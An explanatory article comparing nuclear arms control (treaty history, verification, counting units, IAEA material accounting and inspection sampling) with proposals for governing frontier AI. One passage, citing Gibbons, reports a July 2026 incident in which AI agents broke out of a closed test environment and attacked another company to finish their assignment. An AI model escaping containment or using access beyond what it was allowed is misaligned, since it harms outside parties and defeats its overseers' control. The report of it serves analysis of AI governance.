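# Lessons from nuclear arms control for governing AI: verification, treaty durability and public pressure

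## What nuclear arms control consists of, and why it is compared with AI

Nuclear arms control is the body of agreements by which states limit the number, type, testing or spread of nuclear weapons. In 1946, a year after the first nuclear weapons were built, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. States reached working agreements only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They have concluded more than a dozen since then, and many have lapsed. Researchers, heads of AI companies and government officials now cite this history when they discuss international rules for advanced artificial intelligence.

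### The three families of nuclear agreement

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sorts nuclear arms control agreements into nonproliferation treaties, limits on the forces of the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), and bans on nuclear tests.

Nonproliferation means keeping states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The main treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, could keep them for the time being but committed to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other state that joined promised never to build them, and kept its right to civilian nuclear power. Nearly every country joined. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, North Korea joined and later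 left, and all four built weapons, so there are nine nuclear-armed states today.

Civilian nuclear power complicates the promise because the industry handles both uranium and plutonium. As Baker explains, designing and assembling a bomb is fairly simple compared with obtaining these materials. Centrifuges enrich uranium for reactor fuel by raising the share of the isotope that splits easily, and engineers can rearrange them to enrich it further for weapons. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, which a reprocessing plant can separate out. The NPT therefore requires its non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons.

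The agreements between Washington and Moscow covered arsenals that both sides already had. They set limits on missiles and heavy bombers, and later on the warheads those carried, because missile silos and bombers are big enough to find and count. Most of the limits applied to deployed weapons, meaning those ready to launch, so warheads in storage were usually not covered. One treaty restricted defences against missiles, and another abolished a whole class of missile. The two governments checked each other's compliance, at first only with satellites and from the late 1980s also with inspectors. Baker reports that both are widely thought to have mostly complied.

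Test bans restrict the explosions that states use to prove new weapon designs. The first, in 1963, still allowed underground tests. A treaty banning all tests dates from 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not. Ratification is the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding. Sensors that pick up shock waves and airborne particles can detect tests from far away, and Baker found no clear violation of the test bans that took effect.

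The table lists the main treaties by the year states signed or adopted them. The last one bans nuclear weapons outright for the states that join it, and it doesn't fit well into any of Baker's families.

| Year | Treaty | What it limited | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | In force |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | In force since 1970 |
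| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles | Ended: the US withdrew in 2002 |
| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | Number of US and Soviet long-range missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | US and Soviet underground tests above 150 kilotons | In force since 1990 |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | All US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended: the US withdrew in 2019 |
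| 1991 | START I | US and Soviet long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Expired in 2009 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | All nuclear explosions | Never in force: the US has not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 |
| 2002 | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | Deployed US and Russian long-range warheads | Ended in 2011, when New START took its place |
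| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side | Expired in February 2026 |
| 2017 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Possession, development and use of nuclear weapons by its members | In force since 2021, without any nuclear-armed state |

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing, and verification is judging from that information whether it is keeping the agreement. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), an essay written with James McKeon for readers who work on AI, separates two settings. The IAEA checks civilian industry inside a state, to detect in good time whether a significant quantity of nuclear material has gone missing. Arms control verification takes place between rival states, which agree on a procedure and judge each other's behaviour by it. These procedures range from the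 highly intrusive inspections of the INF Treaty to the remote sensors set up for the CTBT. Panda and McKeon say that AI writers tend to conflate the two settings. An agency that inspects how companies use their computers would face different problems from a pact in which Washington and Beijing watch each other, even if both sent people into the same buildings.

### The regime in late 2026

Every treaty in the table that capped American and Russian missiles, warheads or defences has now ended. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that the last of them, New START, expired on 5 February and that nothing replaced it. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American unease about China's nuclear build-up. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in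 the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that President Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time and that Washington showed no interest. It also notes that a few older agreements survive, such as a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. These are meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, and they do not limit arsenals.

The NPT is still in force but under strain. Its members hold a review conference every five years. The 2026 conference ended in May without a document that all of them could accept, even though, according to Perry World House, the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. France has announced a larger arsenal. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July, only its third such test since the 1980s.

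On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but reached no agreement on weapons. Beijing has long held that the two larger powers should cut their arsenals deeply before asking China to accept limits. It can hold this position because, by Kang's figures, China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Perry World House doubts that a model of arms control built for two superpowers can be adapted to three.

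### How companies make a frontier AI model

*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI models of the time and the companies that build them. Such a model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the question into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and turns the result into text.

The weights start out as random values, and training gives them useful ones. The computer takes a passage of text, predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the actual word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on graded answers and practice tasks to teach it skills such as following instructions and writing working software.

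The amount of calculation involved goes by the name of compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one multiplication or addition. For a model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and its developers train it on 20 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single specialised chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need some 9,500 years for that. Fifty thousand such chips working together would need about ten weeks. (The numbers are illustrative, since leading companies seldom publish their own.)

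Frontier developers need data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling, where fast cables join thousands of chips so that they work on one problem. A training run is the whole computation that turns random weights into a finished model. Baker confines the case for verifiable AI agreements to development that depends on thousands of highly specialised chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, finds that many of them also focus on hardware. Several scholars treat chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium because chips are tangible and their supply chain is concentrated. Chips are harder to detect, though, because they give off no radiation.

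A trained model is much less tangible than the machinery used to train it. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-weight model above takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who holds the file can copy it, and running one copy takes a small fraction of the chips that training took. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download and cannot then recall the copies. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

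### The dispute over the comparison

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often points to the IAEA when people ask him how governments could regulate AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb project to his employees and has likened himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard tried before the war to keep research on nuclear fission secret, and he wrote the 1939 letter, signed by Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. These accounts of Altman and Amodei come from Panda and Chris LaRoche, who criticize the comparison in a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, published what seems to be a Russian translation. Altman uses the comparison to suggest a kind of institution, while Amodei uses it to describe the position of a scientist who fears what his own field is about to produce.

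UN Secretary-General António Guterres also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested a system modelled on the NPT in which only states with good enough domestic regulation could hold powerful chips. The shared reasoning is that nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful and harmful uses, could both do damage on a global scale, and both set rival powers racing. If states that distrusted each other could agree on limits and inspections for nuclear technology, they might do the same for AI. Altman made roughly this appeal to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*, he recalled times when competing countries came together over a powerful new technology, though he did not name nuclear weapons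 in the remarks it quotes. The American representative at the same meeting opposed any global regulator, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

People who want to develop AI faster also invoke nuclear history. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

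Panda and LaRoche accept nuclear history as a starting point for governing AI but not as a template, for two reasons. First, they think the comparison overstates the success of nuclear arms control. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade. There are still only nine, but Panda and LaRoche give treaties only part of the credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost. States that were determined to have the bomb and could withstand the pressure got it. Second, they argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that matter for control. Its ingredients are harder to track, private companies build it and move faster than governments can regulate, and it is spreading into almost every part of the economy. AI has also had no event like Hiroshima to turn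 fear into political action.

Gibbons, writing in the defence journal War on the Rocks the same month, compares who controls the two technologies. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president and Congress can remove one. The heads of AI companies answer to investors, though the releases they decide on could eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons also takes up "surety", the Pentagon's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Governments guard warheads with soldiers, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their product widely. Gibbons's example of weak surety is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment at OpenAI and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them finish their assignment.

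Hatz answers such objections by asking what people use the comparison for. Few of the works in the review propose to copy a nuclear institution whole. They draw on the nuclear case for a vocabulary of rivalry and deterrence, warnings about what failed, and evidence that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Panda and LaRoche wrote one of the sharper attacks on the analogy, yet Panda and McKeon argue that verification is one of the areas where it gives useful guidance. They also warn that, in their own field, limited technology did hold nuclear verification back, but the main obstacles were political.

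## Why rivals accept limits, and why they usually do not

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both should often gain from doing so. An arms race is very expensive and leaves each side facing a better-armed enemy. The first attempt to control nuclear weapons, in 1946, met most of the difficulties that came up again later. The United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union was working on one, and neither would accept limits before the other did.

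### The failure of 1946

Scientists who had built the bomb were already warning of an arms race by January 1946, when the American Secretary of State set up a committee on the control of atomic energy. His deputy, Dean Acheson, led it with David Lilienthal, who had run a large government power company. A group of consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote its plan, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

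*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 the most detailed American proposal of the period for international control of atomic energy. The report assumed that inspectors alone could not stop a state from diverting material to weapons. It proposed that a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. States could still have nuclear power stations, under licence, using fuel that the Authority had treated so that nobody could make a weapon from it. People believed at the time that such treatment was technically possible, but it is not. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single state would be left holding them all if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied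 on openness and cooperation to enforce the rules and did not provide for immediate punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position to the UN. Baruch kept the Authority but left most mining and refining to private companies and added penalties for violators. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no great power should be able to veto it in the Security Council. He worried about what specialists now call breakout time, the time a state needs to obtain a forbidden capability once it decides to break the rules. He thought a state that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within twelve months, perhaps sooner.

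Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately complained that the veto clause was "unrealistic". Acheson thought the clause hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would break down with or without a veto.

The order of the steps mattered far more. Baruch wanted a survey of the world's uranium at the start, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days after Baruch's proposal, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed disarming first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, a UN committee would oversee compliance, and each state would punish violators under its own laws.

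Henry Wallace, Truman's Commerce Secretary, said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of how far its science had got and of how much uranium it had. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed both while the United States kept its bombs, bombers and overseas bases. After the survey, the Americans could still have walked away, knowing which Soviet sites to target. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their arsenal before they had a reliable way to find a Soviet one. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

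Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily wanting an agreement. Many American officials thought the bomb compensated for their shrinking army in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that there is less evidence about Soviet motives than about American ones. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a fair exchange easier to find.

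### How much a state can afford to show

A simple explanation for such failures is that states keep weapons they find useful. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare nuclear with chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, yet worldwide nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, while most governments condemn chemical weapons, which have much less military value. The American National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, goes further and mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. Its position is hard to reconcile with the INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of nuclear missile.

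Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections are an obstacle to agreement because they reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare, they argue, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side in to look.

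A model of this problem has two states. State B can arm, and state A can watch B and respond by attacking it, imposing sanctions or arming in turn. They divide a good worth 1 in each period. A either offers a division or takes one of these actions. B decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then chooses whether to arm in secret. Trying to arm takes resources and succeeds only some of the time. If B succeeds, A finds out and has to offer B more from then on. If B fails, A may still detect the attempt.

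Without an agreement, B tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or responds with force or an arms race. Under an agreement, B refrains from arming in return for a better share. The table gives the quantities that decide whether such a deal can last, with invented numbers for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period compared with the present one | 0.9 |
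| λ | Chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period | 0.2 |
| k | Cost of the attempt to B | 0.1 |
| N | What B can expect in total once it has new arms | 7 |
| V | What B can expect in total if the deal collapses | 3 |
| S | What the two sides together lose if the deal collapses | 1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | unknown |
| W | What A can expect from attacking or out-arming B while B is open to inspectors | unknown |

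At these values, the total the two states have to divide, now and in future, is 1/(1 − δ), or 10. Without a deal, A can expect 6 and B 3.

The transparency condition says that cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − V) − k

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. On the left is S, the most that A can offer B for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that A finds out and withdraws it. With the numbers in the table, A has to detect at least 61% of unfinished attempts. If its satellites and spies can do that, the two sides don't need inspectors. If they can't, B has to open up, and then a security condition applies too:

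1 + δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here the left side adds what A could get by exploiting its access to what B could get by throwing the inspectors out and arming openly. When the sum exceeds everything there is to divide, no offer can keep both states in the deal. In the example W can be at most about 6.3. A could expect 6 from a conflict without inspectors, so inspections may improve its prospects by only about 5%. (Once they do improve them, V and S shift too, and the transparency condition changes slightly.)

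An agreement is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. So when inspections reveal nothing useful for war, the two states can always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because A would catch any violation early enough to be no worse off than if it had never signed.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three very different periods. The first is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, so the United States could not rely on its own intelligence and wanted inspectors to go everywhere, including Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq suspended its programmes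 by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing visits to the sites that mattered for Saddam's safety. In recordings of their meetings, his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and nobody could check that from outside. France insisted on inspectors, but Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had run so low that inspections would have shown France how little Britain could do to keep a promise of protection.

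The two superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites. The INF Treaty covered missiles carried on trucks, which satellites could lose track of at night, so it needed inspectors. The Americans demanded access to any site at any time, until they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories. A deal became possible when negotiators narrowed the access and found ways to protect secrets.

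By Coe and Vaynman's count, these three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows how important the cases are but does not mean that the trade-off caused 40% of all arming. The INF case can also be read more politically, because Moscow's estimate of the danger changed along with the inspection procedures. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Domestic politics has a larger role in Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, because uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

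### Missiles, biotechnology and AI chips

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. An article in War on the Rocks applies to AI the work of Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who use two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely a treaty partner has to look. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wider use means an inspector will see more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

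| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Integration | Result for arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Yes | Low | Limits that satellites can check |
| Nuclear materials | With difficulty | Low | Close inspection, which states tolerate |
| Biotechnology | Hardly | High in the civilian economy | A ban without a permanent inspectorate |
| AI chips | They can see the building, but not what the chips compute | High | No agreement so far |

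Soviet missiles were once hard to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped SALT I at least as much as satellites did. For AI, the satellite explanation suggests developing better sensors, while the separation explanation suggests persuading companies to keep their largest training runs in separate facilities, where outsiders could recognise them.

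Biotechnology is the discouraging case because the same fermenter can produce beer, a vaccine or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain many trade secrets. *War on the Rocks* says that disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls also kept the Biological Weapons Convention from getting an inspectorate.

AI chips fall somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster of many thousands of them is easier for outsiders to observe because it needs power, cooling and parts from a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may train a chatbot and analyse intelligence on the same day. To check that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, usage records and network traffic. Those would also reveal which sites do military work, how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, and how a leading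 company trains its models. Better AI increases this risk, because analysts can use it to draw conclusions from records that looked harmless when a company handed them over. The article proposes equipment that reports only whether a company has complied, though it calls the chance of achieving this against a hostile state conjecture.

Coe and Vaynman mention a cruder solution in a footnote. The powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that any tank would have been an obvious violation. Nobody would have accepted the loss of civilian vehicles. A ban on all large computing clusters would likewise be easier to check than a limit on how they are used, but it would also harm businesses, hospitals and laboratories. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out such civilian losses, which in AI could offset much of what the two sides would save by not racing.

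### Parity, and a lead that might last

Everything so far assumes that both rivals want a deal in principle, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that this comes before any question of enforcement. During the Cold War, rough parity made limits easier to accept. By the 1970s each superpower could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. A country with that ability gains little from another thousand warheads, so it gives up little by accepting a cap. The ABM Treaty preserved this mutual vulnerability by restricting the defences that might have ended it. But John Maurer shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that the Nixon administration combined stability with two other aims, disarmament and advantage over the Soviet Union.

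Panda and LaRoche write, in an essay that Minval published in Russian, that some people now want to recreate mutual vulnerability for the AI race between the United States and China. Zaidi and Dafoe see a difficulty with this, because the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off, while nobody can point to a level at which more capable AI stops being useful. If AI systems do much of the research on their successors, a country that is six months ahead might even extend its lead by using its better models to build the next ones faster.

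The *War on the Rocks* article considers a modest agreement in which Washington and Beijing would declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of compute, without having to stop any. Even so, a government that expected its lead to become permanent would refuse, because each declaration would warn the rival in time to react. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that is behind could still win the leader's agreement by offering concessions. But it is hard to imagine what either country could offer the other in exchange for permanent superiority.

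One reply is that nobody can know whether a lead will last. In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Others were far more confident. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use poor ore, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The monopoly had also been less useful than American leaders hoped, since Byrnes found that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with Moscow. A government that took this history seriously would value its lead in AI less and value knowing what its rival is doing more. But the history also shows that a leader can be badly wrong about its lead and still refuse a deal because of it,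 so the argument only works on governments that already doubt their lead will last.

The other reply is that both countries would suffer if people lost control of advanced AI, whichever of them had built it. Kluth's newspaper column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* explains the difference with two standard games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is the worst outcome. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. If racing carries a serious risk of catastrophe, AI is closer to Chicken, and a government should prefer finishing second to a race in which neither side slows down.

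That gives each side a reason to avoid the crash, but the driver who convinces the other that he won't swerve still wins. Kluth would rather see the two countries play a Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and neither has a reason to leave as long as he trusts the other to stay. That would require both governments to believe that the danger is real and that a joint slowdown would reduce it. They disagree with many of their own experts about whether the danger is real, and whether a slowdown would reduce it depends on verification.

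In autumn 2026 neither the United States nor China seemed ready to slow down. Kluth quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" and says Trump is convinced that the United States is narrowly ahead and has no reason to ease off. Kluth thinks China cannot ease off while it is slightly behind, but he cites no Chinese official, so this is a columnist's inference and weaker evidence than Trump's own words. If he is right, China's position resembles the Soviet one in 1946. A country that is behind may welcome limits on its rival, but it will want to catch up before it accepts any itself.

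## Deciding what to count and checking what a state declares

Before rivals can limit anything, they have to agree on a unit to count. A good unit is one that a rival can observe and that tracks the danger. Nuclear negotiators rarely found a unit that met both conditions well. Governments feared warheads, but a warhead is small enough to hide in a truck, so for decades they counted the silos, submarines and bombers that would deliver the warheads.

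### Launchers, kilograms and kilotons

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 counted launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from. Satellite images could show a new silo being dug, but not how many warheads the missile inside carried. Both sides began fitting several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while the number of launchers barely changed. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the United States, tried to address this with extra limits. It allowed each side 2,400 launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 later, of which no more than 1,200 could be launchers for missiles with several warheads (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*).

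In 1991, START I limited the warheads themselves, to 6,000 a side. It assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads and multiplied that by the number of missiles of that type, so neither country had to open every missile. In 2010, New START dropped these assumed numbers and, as Baker explains, had inspectors count the warheads on actual missiles.

For bombers, New START's count was less realistic than START I's. It counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. START I had counted ten for an American bomber equipped with such missiles. Bombers don't normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so an inspector would usually have found none, and the two governments settled on one as a token figure. A fleet of 50 bombers that can each carry 16 weapons would therefore count as 50 warheads, though it could deliver as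 many as 800. A government could meet part of its required reduction just by applying the new rule. Both sides knew this and accepted it, partly because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack.

For nonproliferation, the IAEA counts nuclear material, because a country without nuclear weapons has no warheads or missiles to count. Its unit is the *significant quantity*, which the agency's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. The figure allows for material lost in manufacturing, so it differs from the critical mass. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else.

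| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Metal of highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

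The times help set how often inspectors visit, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on the material. Baker reports that critics think both the quantities and the times are too high. They think a skilled designer could build a weapon with between an eighth and a half of the listed quantities, and they point out that modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than those the agency assumed.

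Test bans needed a third unit, explosive yield. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons, and seismologists estimated the yield from the strength of the shock wave, which also depends on the rock. The ground under the American test site in Nevada absorbed more of the energy than the ground under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada made Soviet tests look bigger than they were. President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. The two governments later measured explosions at each other's test sites, and the treaty took effect in 1990 with rules for further measurements.

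### Following plutonium through a plant

Under the NPT, a non-nuclear state has to report what nuclear material it has and where. Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so ordinary safeguards leave out mines and ore. The state reports each place separately, which makes lying harder. Baker gives the example of a country that overstates or understates its missiles. A rival would have to know about most of the country's bases to disprove a national total, but one visit can be enough to disprove a declaration that gives a number for every base.

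A nuclear plant divides its floor into accounting areas and keeps a ledger for each. At least once a year or so the operator stops, measures everything on hand, and compares the result with the ledger:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 100 kg, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. It should have 110 kg at the end of the year but finds 104 kg, so 6 kg are unaccounted for.

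Sealed fuel rods can be counted one by one, so any discrepancy in a storeroom of them would point to a mistake or a theft. A separation plant dissolves fuel in acid and pumps it through tanks and pipes. Some plutonium sticks to the equipment, and each measurement of a tank is slightly off. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% when a separation plant balances its material accounts, compared with 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 25% for a store of waste. One per cent of 800 kg is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, so the missing 6 kg could easily be a measurement error.

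The agency has to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. It tries to keep false alarms rare, often around 1%, since each one puts an innocent operator under suspicion. If the threshold is three times the normal error, or 24 kg in this plant, a thief who takes 8 kg will set off the alarm only about 2% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 16 kg raises the chance of detection to 16% but also causes more false alarms. The normal error grows with the amount of plutonium, so a plant that handles ten times as much has a normal error of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

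More frequent stocktaking helps a good deal. If the operator in the example closed the books every month, the error in each balance would fall to roughly a kilogram, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would be obvious. A thief who took two thirds of a kilogram each month could still go unnoticed. The agency therefore adds up the gaps over several periods to see whether they are consistently in the same direction. However, an instrument that always reads slightly high produces the same pattern as a theft.

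Operators can also hide a theft by making the plant's material accounts appear to balance. The methods listed by the IAEA include recording more waste than the plant threw away, filling containers with dummy material, and borrowing material from another plant during inspections. Overstating waste is a favoured method because waste is permanently removed from the accounts and is hard to measure.

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so they leave equipment behind. After checking a container, they close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. The simplest seals are single-use wire or fibre-optic loops with a unique number and unique markings. Others contain a battery and a circuit that monitors the loop continuously and logs each opening. Cameras cover the rooms, and radiation detectors at the exits detect plutonium passing through. If the seal is intact and the cameras recorded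 nothing suspicious, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, since someone may have cut it by accident or in an emergency, so inspectors remeasure the contents.

Inspectors also check the building against its declared floor plan, during construction and afterwards, because a hidden room or an extra pipe would let material move without appearing in the accounts. When material arrives and leaves between visits, the operator reports each delivery and holds it for a fixed time, during which inspectors may come at short notice. According to Baker, the agency carried out 2,900 inspections a year around 2020 and checked 25,000 seals. A full stocktaking at one large plant can take ten inspectors two weeks.

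### How many containers to open

Even a team of ten cannot measure everything, so inspectors take a random sample. The size of the sample depends on how many items the operator would have to falsify to get away with a significant quantity:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d is the number falsified, and b is the chance inspectors will accept of missing every falsified item. If they check n of the N items, each falsified item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of going unchecked. The chance that all d go unchecked is about (1 − n/N) raised to the power d. Setting that equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

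If a store holds 200 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each, a thief needs to empty ten of them to collect 8 kg. Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of missing all ten need to open 52 containers, since 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) is 51.8. The IAEA usually works with three levels of detection probability, and the effort they require differs greatly.

| Chance of finding at least one of 10 emptied containers among 200 | Containers to open |
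|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 5 |
| 50% (medium) | 14 |
| 90% (high) | 42 |
| 95% (the example above) | 52 |

The formula is a conservative approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that, in every case that matters for safeguards, an exact calculation gives the same sample size or one that is smaller by up to three items. In the example above, the exact calculation gives 51.

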